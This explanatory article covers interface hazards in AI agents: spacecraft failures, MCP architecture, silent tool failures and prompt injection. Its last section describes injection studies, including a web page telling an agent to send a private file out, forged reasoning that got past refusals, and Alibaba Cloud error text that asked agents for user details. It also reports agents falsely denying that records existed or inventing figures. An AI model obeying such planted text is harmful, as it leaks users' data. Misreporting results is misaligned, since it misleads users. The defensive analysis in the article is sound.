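# Interface hazards in AI agents: failures at the boundaries between models, tools and data

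## What is an interface hazard, and where are the interfaces in an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. At each step, the model reads its input, chooses an action, and reads the result before choosing again. The action is usually a call to a tool, which is an outside program such as a search engine, a calendar or a company database. The model, tools, documents and permissions usually come from different people, who may never have spoken to one another. The deployer is the person or organization that combines them and puts the agent to use.

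An interface hazard is a condition that can lead to loss and that arises from how a system's parts interact, even when each part meets its own specification. In AI agents, these hazards take four main forms. The model can misread a tool's output. It can treat a sentence in a document as an instruction from its user. One tool's description can change how the model uses another tool. And the agent can use a valid permission for something the user never intended. The idea predates language models and comes from safety engineering, where people studying aircraft and spacecraft accidents kept finding losses in which no part had failed.

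### Accidents without a broken part

Engineers have long analyzed complicated machines by splitting them into components, estimating how likely each one is to fail, and combining the estimates into a figure for the whole system. They then make the system safer with stronger parts, spare parts, and barriers that stop one failure from causing the next. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe this approach in their handbook on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that looks for unsafe interactions as well as broken parts.

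The arithmetic works only if each component operates independently and behaves the same way in the assembled system as it does when tested alone. There can also be no feedback loops or other indirect effects, and the analyst must be able to examine the interactions two components at a time. The electromechanical systems of the 1960s came close enough to meeting these conditions for the method to work, but systems with a lot of software often don't.

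Software also does not wear out. A program can behave consistently and meet its requirements exactly, yet still be unsafe because the requirements specify unsafe behavior. *An STPA Primer* (Leveson, 2013) makes this point and distinguishes component failure accidents, in which one or more parts fail, from component interaction accidents, in which every part is working but the way the parts act on each other causes the loss. Component interaction accidents still involve a human mistake, typically in the design or the requirements, but inspecting each part separately will not reveal it.

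Leveson and Thomas give an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A local rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the rental cars would not start at the other end, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. More reliable devices would not have prevented this, because the devices had worked as designed.

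### Two losses at Mars

NASA lost two spacecraft at Mars within about ten weeks in late 1999. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built both, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs planetary missions for NASA, managed the program.

Mars Polar Lander was designed to land on three legs under engine power. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so each leg carried a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The sensors were known to sometimes give a brief false signal when the legs sprang open, about 1,500 metres up, while the lander was still hanging from its parachute. The flight software checked each sensor 100 times a second and treated two consecutive positive readings as touchdown. In tests, the false signal often lasted long enough to produce both readings.

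The software was supposed to ignore the sensors until radar showed the lander 40 metres above the surface. But it began sampling them much earlier, because engineers had learned on other missions to avoid sudden jumps in processor load, and it stored the readings. At 40 metres it checked for faulty sensors. By then the sensors were no longer signalling touchdown, so they passed. The earlier touchdown reading was still in memory, so the software shut off the engines. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) puts the resulting impact at about 22 metres per second, against a planned 2.4.

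That sequence is a reconstruction, because the lander sent no data during its descent. The review board had little doubt about this cause but could not rule out others.

The system requirements prohibited using the sensor data above a set altitude, but did not mention the false signal that the rule was meant to guard against. The rule was left out when engineers wrote the software requirements from the system requirements. Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, concludes that the designers did not account for the false signals because their requirements did not describe them. The engineer responsible for the sensors, who would probably have known about the signals, did not attend the software reviews.

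Engineers had at least two chances to catch the problem before the landing. In June 1998 technicians deployed the legs with the touchdown software running, but the sensors were not connected because of an error in a wiring drawing. The technicians corrected the wiring but did not repeat the deployment. Shortly before the landing, a team of more than fifty senior JPL experts listed a premature touchdown signal among the ways the mission could fail, but they were satisfied with Lockheed Martin's account of how the software had been designed and tested. For the next lander, engineers fixed the problem by adding one line of code that cleared the stored reading.

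Mars Climate Orbiter had been lost first, in September, because two programs used different units. The spacecraft occasionally fired small thrusters to remove momentum that built up in its flywheels. A program on the ground calculated the push from each firing and wrote it to a file, which the navigators' software used to calculate the spacecraft's path. The file gave the push in pound-force seconds, but the navigation software read the numbers as newton-seconds. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the software underestimated the effect of the firings by that factor, as NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains.

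Each error was small, but the errors added up over the nine-month journey because a lopsided solar array made the firings 10 to 14 times more frequent than the navigators expected. The last course correction was meant to give a closest approach of 226 kilometres from the planet. Calculations after the loss, with the units corrected, gave 57 kilometres, and the Orbiter needed at least 80 to survive.

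No program crashed and no error message appeared, because a number in the wrong unit is still valid input. The navigators noticed that something was wrong in April 1999, within a week of first using the files. But their tracking could not directly measure most of the thrust, which acted at right angles to the line between the spacecraft and Earth. They pursued the discrepancy by email instead of through the project's formal system for reporting anomalies.

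### A test for interface hazards

The Orbiter is the more famous of the two examples but the less pure one, because one part did not follow the agreed interface with another. The written specification called for newton-seconds, and NASA's board found that the ground software had not complied.

The cases differ in whether each part met its own specification and whether the specifications together still allowed the hazard. On the Orbiter, one part did not meet its specification, and following the specifications would have prevented the loss. On the Lander, each part met its specification and the specifications still allowed the hazard, though this depends on which document counts as the software's specification. The sensors behaved as the people who tested them knew they would, and the software met the requirements its programmers had. But the system requirements had contained the missing sentence,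 and JPL's board describes the software as "not properly implemented" against what its designers intended. The document the programmers worked from seems the fairer choice, since they could hardly meet a requirement that nobody had passed on to them.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. After the Orbiter was lost, with the Lander about three weeks from Mars, NASA's board told the Lander project to verify its units and to audit whether the data passing between JPL and Lockheed Martin complied with the interface specification. That was sound advice for a violated specification, but it could do little about the Lander's own defect, because a compliance audit checks against the specification and the defect lay in what the software specification left out.

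Most research on software defects judges software against its intended requirements. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) defines a fault as a discrepancy between those requirements and what a developer implemented. It traces faults in MCP software, a large family of agent software, to the development kits, the language models, and the code of the programs that offer tools. Each of these is a part that someone can repair, whereas an interface hazard in the strict sense can't be traced to a fault in any single part.

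It is harder to judge whether a component met its specification when the component is a language model. Flight software comes with a document that lists what it must do, but nobody writes one that covers every sentence a model might read. Taraghi and colleagues also note that small changes in a prompt's wording or layout can change the output considerably. A model can therefore meet its specification only in the loose sense that it did the sort of thing its maker built it to do, such as follow instructions or pick a tool whose description fits the request. People will disagree about borderline cases, and a model that ignores a clear and correct warning from a tool looks more like a component failure than an interface hazard.

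### One turn of the loop

Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced in November 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's development kits, a fourfold rise within the year. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use MCP, but they show that building agents this way has become common.

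The protocol has three roles. The host is the AI application, such as a chat program or a coding assistant. A server is a program that can offer tools, resources (data such as files for the model to read) and prompts (here meaning reusable templates). The word "server" misleads newcomers, because an MCP server may be a small program on the user's own laptop. The client is a component inside the host that maintains the connection to a single server, so a host with five servers runs five clients.

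Suppose a user asks an assistant to move a meeting to Thursday. Before the model can act, it needs a list of the available tools, which the client requests from the server. Each entry has a name, a tool description in ordinary language, and a schema, which specifies in machine-readable form the fields and values the tool accepts. The host places the list in the model's context (all the text the model receives at a given step), along with the user's request, the host developer's instructions, and the descriptions from any other servers. The model can't see the calendar program's code, so it has to rely on the server developer's description of what the program does.

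Next the model emits a call, which consists of a tool's name and values for its fields. The call is only text, so the calendar doesn't change unless the host executes it. The host can first check the call against the schema, which will catch a missing date but not a valid date that falls on the wrong Thursday.

If the host goes ahead, its client sends the request to the server, which carries it out under some credential, such as an access token for the user's calendar account or the permissions of whoever is logged in to the laptop. A draft of the Model Context Protocol specification makes the host responsible for connection permissions, consent requirements and the user's authorization decisions. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, advises that a server's token should give access only to what its tools need, and that limits on scope should not depend on the agent's good behavior.

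Much of the context stays in the host when the request is sent. The specification intentionally limits how much of the prompts a server can see (Model Context Protocol, 2025). This is sensible, since a calendar server should not read the rest of the conversation. As a result, however, the server can check whether the credential is valid but often can't tell whether the user asked for this change or the model arrived at it some other way.

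Finally, the server returns a response, the host adds it to the context as text, and the model reads it at the next step. The response might be a confirmation, a list of times without a time zone, or the body of an invitation that a stranger wrote. It goes into the same context as the user's request. The model has to work out what the text means and who wrote it, and then the loop starts again.

Taraghi and colleagues describe an opening exchange in which client and server agree on a protocol version and on what each supports. The July 2026 release removed this exchange. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), every request is now self-contained and includes its version and capabilities. This simplifies communication between client and server but does not change the model's side of the loop.

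This loop makes it awkward to analyze an agent part by part. Each result feeds back into the context and can alter the next call, and the older methods assume that such feedback is absent. A developer who tests a tool alone also can't be sure that the model will use it the same way when its description appears among twenty others.

### The boundaries and who builds them

Meaning, authority and trust can each be lost as text and requests pass from one part to the next. The Orbiter's units are an example of lost meaning. Authority is the link between what a credential permits and what the user wanted. Trust here means knowing who wrote a piece of text and whether that person has any right to give the agent orders. The table follows the loop in order.

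| Boundary | Who usually builds each side | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description to model | The server's developer writes the description; the model's maker trains the model that reads it | Trust: a description is an outsider's text, and the model relies on it to choose its actions |
| Model to host | The model's maker; the host's developer | Meaning: a call can fit the schema and miss the request |
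| Host to server | The host's developer; the server's developer, with a credential from the user or deployer | Authority: the credential shows what the agent may do, and the user's purpose stays behind |
| Server to outside service or document | The server's developer; the owner of the service or the author of the document | Meaning and trust: the server may pass on data whose units, age or authorship it does not record |
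| Result to model | The server's developer; the model's maker | Meaning and trust: data and other people's sentences enter the context beside the user's request |

One company may fill several of these roles. If it writes both the host and the servers, their developers can at least meet, which the Lander's sensor engineer and programmers did not do. A deployer who uses a stranger's server may have little information beyond the tool descriptions and whatever documentation the stranger wrote.

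The Model Context Protocol does not fill the gap. Its overview limits the protocol's scope to the exchange of context and leaves each application to decide how to use its model and manage what the model reads. The November 2025 specification states that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles, and that implementors "SHOULD" build robust consent and authorization flows and appropriate access controls. In technical standards, the capitalized "SHOULD" marks a recommendation, which a developer may set aside for good reason. A host with a weak consent screen and the server it connects to can therefore both conform to the protocol while the hazard between them remains.

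## What goes wrong when a tool's answer is well formed but misunderstood?

Even without an attacker, a model can send a sensible request to a tool and get back a well-formed response, marked as a success, that answers a different question. This is a silent failure, a wrong or unintended result that looks like a success and produces no error message. The agent usually carries on because it has no error to react to. The navigators of the Mars Climate Orbiter could compare their thruster file with a radio signal from the spacecraft, but an agent searching a commercial database often has only the database's response.

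*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial web services that agents can use as tools. It examined what predicts a silent failure, whether models run into such failures on ordinary tasks, and what the user is then told.

### Four calls to a people-search service

One of the services searches a database of people by job and employer. Li and colleagues called it four times, changing only how they wrote two of the search terms.

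| Seniority | Company size | Records returned |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | left out | 160,884 |

All four responses carried HTTP's standard success code, and none had an error field. The first call used the service's own vocabulary. The second used "vice_president" instead of "vp" and returned no matches, which would wrongly suggest that companies of that size had no vice presidents. The published schema describes the seniority field only as text, so it doesn't rule out "vice_president".

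The third call had the right job title but punctuated the company size incorrectly. The service expects "51,200" for a company with 51 to 200 employees, which most English readers would take for a single large number. When the caller wrote "51-200", the service reported success and returned 160,884 records, exactly as many as when the caller left the company size out. It had accepted the filter but not applied it. Li and colleagues call this a silent drop and think it is more dangerous than the empty result. Zero records may make a careful reader suspicious, but 160,884 records look like the result of a productive search, even though most of them fall outside the requested size range.

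*SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 55 studies and lists 36 kinds of agent failure, one of which is a valid response that misses the caller's intent. Its example, taken from an earlier study, is a medical literature search that returned papers from 2024 when the query was for 2020. Such examples show that the problem exists, but counting cases requires a way to recognize them without knowing the right answer in advance.

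### Comparing three calls

A single response can't reveal a silent drop, because the caller doesn't know how many records to expect. Li and colleagues therefore made three kinds of call for each search field: a base call without the field, one with a valid value, and one with a malformed version of that value. They reduced each response to a signature: the number of results and the identities of the first five.

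If the service rejects the malformed value, the failure is visible. If the third signature matches the second, the service recognized the variant and handled it correctly. If the third response is empty but the second was not, this is the "vice_president" case. If the third signature matches the base call, the service silently dropped the field. Any other result means that the service interpreted the value as something else.

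Software testers had already used comparisons of this kind to find bugs in web services. Li and colleagues automated the comparison and chose malformed values that a language model might write, such as synonyms, plurals, changes of case, a hyphen in place of an underscore, and misspelled field names.

Live databases can change during testing. One query returned 3,216,043 results and then 3,216,042 two calls later, so the researchers ran each base call twice to measure the drift. One vendor used the same error code for a bad value and for too many requests, so they repeated every rejection to see whether it persisted. Of the 135 fields they began with, they excluded 22 because the service rejected even the supposedly valid value. They excluded another 42 because the valid value did not change the results, so they could not have detected a dropped value. The service may always ignore some of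 those 42 fields, so the count of silent failures is probably too low.

### Rules that only a person can read

The best predictor of a silent failure was where the service's developer had written the rule for a field. Software can check each request against a rule that the schema expresses as a list of allowed values, a fixed format or a numeric range, but only a reader can apply a rule written as a sentence in the description.

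To see how common each practice is, Li and colleagues examined 2,501 public OpenAPI documents, which describe web services in a standard machine-readable format. Of their 721,320 fields, 15.2% had at least one limit that a program could check, and 7.5% had a list of allowed values. In 40.1% of the documents, at least one rule appeared in prose but not in the schema.

Not all of the other 85% of fields are hazardous, since some, such as a person's name, need no list of allowed values. A cautious text search found that only 0.3% of the fields listed their allowed values solely in prose. Among services described for agents on Monid, a commercial platform, the figure was 2.4%. Li and colleagues suspect it is higher there because people write descriptions for agents by hand, while software generates many public documents from source code, where the list already exists. If so, the hazard is more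 common in the tools that agents are most likely to encounter.

The live tests covered 219 malformed values at 27 vendors. Excluding values that services interpreted correctly, none of the 111 tests of fields with machine-checkable limits failed silently. Where the rule was stated only in prose, 44 of 61 tests failed silently.

Much of this contrast arises because every request went through Monid, which gives customers access to many vendors through one account and checks each request against the schema before passing it on. Monid's check caught 110 of the 111 bad values in the first group, so the vendors never received them, and nobody knows how the vendors would have responded. The result is therefore better evidence about validators than about vendors. A validator can enforce rules that are in the schema but lets everything else through, and that difference still matters in practice for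 an agent whose requests pass through one.

Every rejection from Monid identified the invalid field and listed the accepted values, while the 14 rejections from vendors reported only that the input was invalid. An agent can use Monid's message to correct its call, but has to guess what to change after a vendor's. Monid's own checking was uneven, though. Of five requests to different services, each with a field missing from the service's schema, one failed and four went through with the extra field ignored. A misspelled field name can therefore be dropped without an error, just as a malformed value can.

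The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with the organization that runs Monid. They argue that their findings embarrass the vendors rather than promote the platform, but a study in which Monid's validator catches 110 errors does reflect well on Monid. The audit of public documents does not depend on the company, and the researchers released a record of every call so that others can check their findings. The sample is narrower than the number of vendors suggests, because it includes only services available through Monid that read data without changing it and cost two cents or less per call. The paper's counts also conflict, with 22 vendors and 64 silent failures in an appendix table but 27 and 44 in the main text. In both versions, no field with a machine-checkable limit failed silently.

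### Twelve models and a list they could not see

A service that mishandles malformed values causes harm only if models send them. Li and colleagues gave twelve models from eight families simple tasks in ordinary English, such as finding people who work in human resources at American companies. They ran every call against a live service, a different people-search database with its own vocabulary.

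The test used three fields whose rules were all written in prose. The description of the department field gave one example, "executive", out of the 18 terms the service accepts, and the models failed on all 88 attempts. They chose reasonable terms, but the service accepts "hr" for human resources and returns nothing for "human_resources". The descriptions of the other two fields listed the accepted terms more fully, and only 9 of 178 attempts failed silently. When asked for vice presidents, the models usually picked "executive", the closest of the three available seniority levels.

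The researchers then moved the allowed values into the schema. Failures on the department field fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89, and across all three fields only 3 of 395 calls used a value outside the list. The change takes one line of schema, but the person whose agent fails often can't edit the schema.

This comparison changes two things at once, because the schema both gives the model the missing words and lets a validator reject wrong ones. Most of the improvement probably came from providing the words, because failures fell much less on the two fields that already had fuller descriptions, from 9 of 178 to 1 of 176. A complete list in an ordinary sentence might also have fixed most of the department errors, but a validator can't use that sentence to catch the rest.

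The experiment was also easier than normal use, because the researchers showed the models only three of the service's twenty fields. When all twenty were shown, two models made up values they could not have known on every call, including a marker for the next page of results. Five other models never did this. One model put an asterisk in every field, apparently as a wildcard, though there is no mention of wildcards in the schema. Li and colleagues advise developers to show models fewer fields, since each field whose rule is stated only in prose gives the model another chance to fail.

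### What the user hears

An agent does little harm if it gets an empty result and reports it cautiously. To find out what agents do, the researchers let the models see the service's response, try again, and write a final answer. Of 192 complete runs, 94 ended with zero records.

In 11 of those 94 runs the model tried another value, and none of the retries found any records. For information security staff, the models tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the service accepts "it", which a model will not find by trying synonyms. One model looking for engineers removed the filter and received 42,619,384 records, so its attempted repair also produced a silent drop.

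A separate model then classified the final answers. In 41% of the runs the agent said that no such people existed, and in 28% it said so without qualification. One answer read, "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." In 12% of the runs the agent made up a figure. One model estimated 5 to 7 million engineers, which may well be closer to the truth than zero but did not come from the agent's database.

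Most of the answers included some caution, and Li and colleagues accept that their data do not show agents blindly reporting false results. But a warning that the search may be incomplete leaves the problem for the user to find, who usually knows less than the agent about how the search was run. In control runs, where the service returned real records, the models did not deny that the people existed, so the empty result prompted the false denials.

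### A smaller request than the user made

The researchers repeated the trial with two more vendors and got no empty results in 355 calls. One vendor had a field that required language codes, but the field's description didn't list them. The missing list did no harm, because the codes belong to a well-known public standard and the models wrote "en", "es" and "fr" without it.

The other vendor lists cars for sale, and its documentation describes a car's condition as "used or new". The service also accepts "cpo", for certified pre-owned cars, which carry a dealer's or maker's guarantee. When asked to find certified pre-owned cars, the models sent "used" in all 23 calls and got back 21 plausible listings of the wrong kind. Li and colleagues call this a semantic downgrade, in which the model weakens the request to the nearest option in the documentation.

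The three-call comparison can't detect a semantic downgrade, because "used" is a valid value and the service applies it correctly. Only someone who knows what the user wanted can see the error. Adding the full list of values to the schema also removed this problem, which fell from 23 of 179 calls to 0 of 176.

This case closely fits the definition of an interface hazard. The model followed the documentation, and the service returned the cars that the call described. The only defect was a short sentence in the documentation that left out one option. Three vendors are too few to show how often this happens elsewhere, and the rates from these trials apply only to the fields that the researchers chose.

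### Faults that developers noticed

Bug reports cover a wider range of failures, but only those that someone noticed. Two studies from 2026 collected such reports for software that uses the Model Context Protocol.

Taraghi and colleagues started with 13,555 public code repositories that used MCP's Python development kit and kept 279 that were reasonably popular, recently active and contained MCP software rather than tutorials. They used a language model to sort the closed issues in those repositories, which left 3,282 bug reports. They then grouped the reports by topic, picked out 407 that concerned MCP and labeled them by hand.

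Three categories account for 88% of the labels: faults in how the server defined, ran or connected its tools (31.7%), faults between the server and the host application (28.6%), and faults in the server's own setup, such as a missing software package (27.5%). The rest were documentation and ordinary programming errors. The researchers conclude that MCP faults are concentrated at the boundaries between components.

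That conclusion follows partly from the method. The categories are defined by where in the architecture a fault arises or is repaired, and the researchers had already selected reports about MCP, a protocol that exists to connect components. The 407 MCP reports made up about one in eight of all bug reports in the same repositories, fewer than the reports about the user interface. Many of the MCP faults were also easy to notice, because a program would not install, start or connect. Only a few resembled silent failures. In five, a tool logged an operation as successful although it had not had the intended effect.

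Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, come closer to silent failures because they excluded installation problems and studied faults that appear while a server is running. They gathered 473 active repositories from two public catalogs, selected the 200 with the most discussion of faults, and searched those for terms specific to MCP. They read 2,016 discussions, confirmed 833 runtime faults, and sorted them into 11 categories. Tool faults were the largest category at 23%, followed by data and schema faults at about 18% and state and configuration faults at about 17%. Faults in the basic exchange of messages were less common.

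Some servers returned a well-formed success response even though they had done the wrong thing. Owotogbe and colleagues do not count these cases separately, but one of their examples closely matches the people-search failure. A server that stores notes could find them when the path contained a hyphen, but returned an empty result when the path had an underscore instead, although the notes were there. In another case, a user set one logging plug-in not to record the content of responses, but a second plug-in that shared the same code had the opposite setting, which overrode the user's choice without warning.

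Both teams also surveyed developers. Two thirds of the 41 people who answered Taraghi and colleagues had met problems with handling tool responses, more than for any other type of fault. Only 18 of the 407 bug reports were about such problems. The gap could mean that these faults often go unreported, but the survey is small, and the category also includes responses that are too long. Among the 55 developers who answered Owotogbe and colleagues, 67% had seen a server fail to pass on a tool's result properly. They also state that the average respondent had met 20 of their 27 types of fault, but their table implies about 12, since each type was familiar to 44% of respondents on average.

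Neither set of bug reports can show how common silent failures are. Owotogbe and colleagues chose repositories for the richness of their discussions and warn against treating their counts as rates. Both studies also used closed reports, and a developer can't file a report about a wrong answer that nobody noticed. Visible faults are more likely to be reported. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes 9.2% of reported issues to tools, and one type it describes is input that doesn't fit a tool's schema. People notice this fault because validation stops the input before the tool runs.

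### When the model misreads a good answer

In the cases so far, the model mostly reads the tool's response accurately, but the response is misleading. A model can also misread correct information. The evidence suggests that models do this less often than they ignore the information, at least when agents work in groups.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer. In each, agents answered a question separately and then debated it over several rounds. In 300 of the debates, an agent ignored a relevant result from a tool or document, or did not share it with the others. An agent misread such a result in only 14. Agents were about 2.8 times as likely to ignore a result after they had agreed too early as at the same stage of other debates.

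Those 14 cases are weak evidence that misreading is rare in agents generally. Most of the tasks were exam-style questions or short programs, and the tools were simple, such as a calculator and a text search. Pitre and colleagues note that they did not fully cover tasks that depend heavily on tools. They also used a language model to label the failures from records of the debates. Its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels, but neither the model nor the annotators could have spotted a silent drop, because the record would show only an agent quoting its tool correctly.

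Older work found that models had far more trouble reading tool responses. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk et al., 2025), a study led by IBM Research, tested 15 models on 1,298 questions about real responses from services such as hotel booking and company filings. The responses were in JSON, a common format that nests labeled values inside one another, and averaged between 24,000 and 74,000 characters depending on the service. GPT-4o, then a leading model, got at most 77% right. As responses grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens (word fragments), accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral Large.

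All of those models are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but newer models may still make the same types of error. One model, asked for the area of a hotel room, gave the area of a different room in the same tool response. A more capable model should get this right. But some hotel records had three fields called "name", "room_name" and "name_without_policy", and even a more capable model may not be able to choose between them if nothing explains the difference. Kate and colleagues found that adding a schema of the response improved accuracy by up to 12%. The gain was most consistent when models wrote a short program to extract the answer instead of reading the response directly, where the schema helped all 15 models.

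### Dollars, cents and seconds

The hyphen in "51-200" causes confusion about format. Confusion about units, which led to the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, is harder to catch. tianpan.co's *Your Tool Schema Validates Types, Not Units*, a blog post for software developers, describes an agent that needs to refund a customer $42 and sends the tool an amount of 4200. The refund is correct if the tool counts in cents, but if it counts in dollars, the customer receives $4,200.

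A schema that requires a number can't detect a wrong unit, because it accepts both 42 and 4200. Setting a minimum and maximum seldom helps, because 500 is a plausible refund whether it means $5 or $500. Likewise, a time limit of 30 could be in seconds or milliseconds. Both conventions appear often in a model's training data, and the model has to infer which one a particular tool uses. Some payment services count in the smallest unit of each currency, and an agent that knows this can still get the amount wrong. Dollar amounts need multiplying by 100 but yen amounts do not, so an agent that multiplies both charges customers paying in yen a hundred times too much.

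This reasoning is sound, but the post contains no measurements, and none of the studies described here isolates unit errors. Pitre and colleagues group them with arithmetic, rounding and precision errors in a category that appears in 149 of their 3,211 failed debates. *BabelArena* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents in many languages, uses a single label for dates, numbers, currencies and units in the wrong format. The surveys in the two MCP studies have no separate heading for units. It is therefore unclear how often agents send an amount in the wrong unit. Bug reports would look much the same whether these errors were rare or common but hard to notice.

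Moving allowed values into the schema worked well for job departments, but it does not carry over directly to money because nobody can list every valid amount. tianpan.co recommends putting the unit in the field's name, as in "amount_cents", so that the model has to write the unit just before the number. This is easy to do and plausible, though the post doesn't test it. The post also suggests that tools should check whether an amount makes sense and explain any rejection. Its own sample message shows how easy it is to confuse units, since it questions a refund of 4,200 cents on the grounds that the customer asked for $42, which is the same amount.

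It also suggests rejecting any refund larger than the original charge. This would stop the $4,200 refund on a $42 purchase, but not the opposite mistake, in which the agent sends 42 to a tool that takes amounts in cents and the customer gets back 42 cents.

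## Why can text that an agent only reads change what it does?

A tool's result can contain written instructions. An agent may follow them even though the user never asked for the actions they describe and the writer has no authority over the agent. This is called prompt injection, and it happens when the model treats text in the material the agent reads as an instruction.

The software developer Simon Willison introduced the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. In 2023 Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described the indirect form, which matters most for agents. The attacker leaves text in a web page or file that the system will later process, and never communicates with the system directly.

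### One stream of text

A model receives its whole context as a single sequence of tokens. The host tags each part as the developer's instructions, the user's messages, tool results or the model's own reasoning. Model makers use examples to train their models to rank the developer's instructions above the user's and to treat tool results as information rather than commands. No separate program enforces this ranking, and the tags are themselves tokens in the sequence.

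Databases had a problem that looks similar. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and a carelessly written website builds its queries by pasting in whatever a visitor types. A visitor who types SQL can then read or change the whole database. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the query so that the database engine never interprets that text as an instruction.

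*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. A database engine processes instructions and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve the application. Developers can train the model to disregard such lines, mark the CV as data, or try to detect the attack. But these defences all try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not have one, and he thinks nobody will probably ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

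David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they can't fully repair a language model, so they should limit what it can do when fooled. He advises developers to assume that an attacker could directly use every tool the model can call, and to consider leaving the model out if they can't accept that risk. He also warns against blocking known attack phrases, since there are endless ways to reword them.

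A model that predicts next tokens might still learn to reliably distinguish instructions from text it is only meant to read. Models learn many distinctions that nobody built into them, such as the difference between French and Spanish. Finding out whether they have learned this one requires experiments.

### How models judge who is speaking

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how models internally represent the source of a text. They took ordinary passages from the web and made five versions of each, tagged as the developer's text, the user's text, the model's reasoning, the model's answer or a tool's output. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because all five versions had the same words, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag.

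The researchers then applied the classifier to real conversations. In a short exchange about gardening, it rated the model's own reasoning as 85% likely, on average, to be reasoning. The average was 83% with all the tags removed, and 85% again when the researchers wrapped the entire conversation in user tags, which labeled every word as the user's.

The same thing happened at the boundary between user text and tool output, which matters most for agents. Across four models and 200 conversations, text that users had written still scored between 76% and 88% as user text after the researchers put it inside a tool's tags. Its score as tool output never passed 20%. The classifier had been trained only to identify tags, but it was responding to style. This suggests that the models use much the same internal signal for text that has the user's tag and text that sounds like the user. Ye and colleagues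 call this role confusion.

How strongly the command scored as user text also predicted whether the agent would follow it. In 1,000 trials, an agent had to summarize a web page that contained a command to send a private file to an outside server. The researchers kept the command the same and varied the text around it. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time where the command scored lowest as user text and 70% of the time where it scored highest. The surrounding text might also have affected the agent in some other way, although the link held when the researchers controlled for who the text claimed was speaking.

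A second experiment is better evidence that style is the cause. The researchers added false reasoning, written to resemble the target model's own, to harmful requests that six OpenAI models almost always refused. About 60% of the attacks then succeeded. Plausible and absurd reasons worked about equally well. But when another model rewrote the same arguments in a different style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

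Ye and colleagues conclude from this that models resist known attacks mainly by memorizing what attacks look like rather than by recognizing where the text came from. Memorized defenses fail when the wording is new. They can also interfere with legitimate requests. A model that has learned to treat uploads as suspicious will do so even when the user asks for one, and control then passes from the user to the model's judgment of what is acceptable.

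The classifier results come from four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the models in the second experiment date from 2025. The percentages are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, for which nobody has yet published the same measurements.

### An official error message

Even a model that always knew where a text came from would have to decide what to do with it. Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company, provided an example in the first week of December 2026.

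A developer who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX was using an AI agent to run queries through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. After about an hour of normal use, calls to several services began to return errors. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), some of the errors contained a long block of English text, addressed to the agent, in place of the normal answer. The text included requests for the computer's login name, the developer's email address from his version-control settings, the public internet address, and the location of the project's code. It also included questions about which agent and model were running and about the agent's task, instructions and available tools. The developer noted that his queries needed none of this information, and he did not supply it.

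He then tried to find out where the text came from. He repeated the requests with a separate program that checked the server's certificate, which was valid for the company's domain. He also found nothing on his computer that could have altered the traffic. The text also appeared when he used a different program, but only if the request carried the official tool's exact identifying string. With a slightly different string, he got ordinary errors. These checks suggest that the text came from the service itself, but he ran them all on one machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the behavior.

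On 2 December the company confirmed that the text was its own and described the responses as a security countermeasure. It said an agent's frequent calls had triggered an anti-abuse rule, which blocked the requests and asked for details of the task's environment. It said it would have used the details only for security. It also said that in future it would take such measures only on conclusive evidence of malicious use, and that "countermeasure information will no longer ...".

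The explanation is incomplete, because the developer also got the text in reply to a single request. The Hacker News suggests that his earlier hour of heavy use may have left a trace, but could not confirm this. There is no evidence that any agent sent the data, and the company has not said whether it received any.

A valid certificate identifies who sent a message, but it does not show that the user wanted the agent to carry out the request in it. In this case, the user had chosen the provider, installed its tool and logged in to its service, and all of that was genuine.

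### A defect in the model or a failure at the boundary?

People who build and study agents disagree about whether training can remove prompt injection. If it can, the model is a faulty component, and its maker should repair it.

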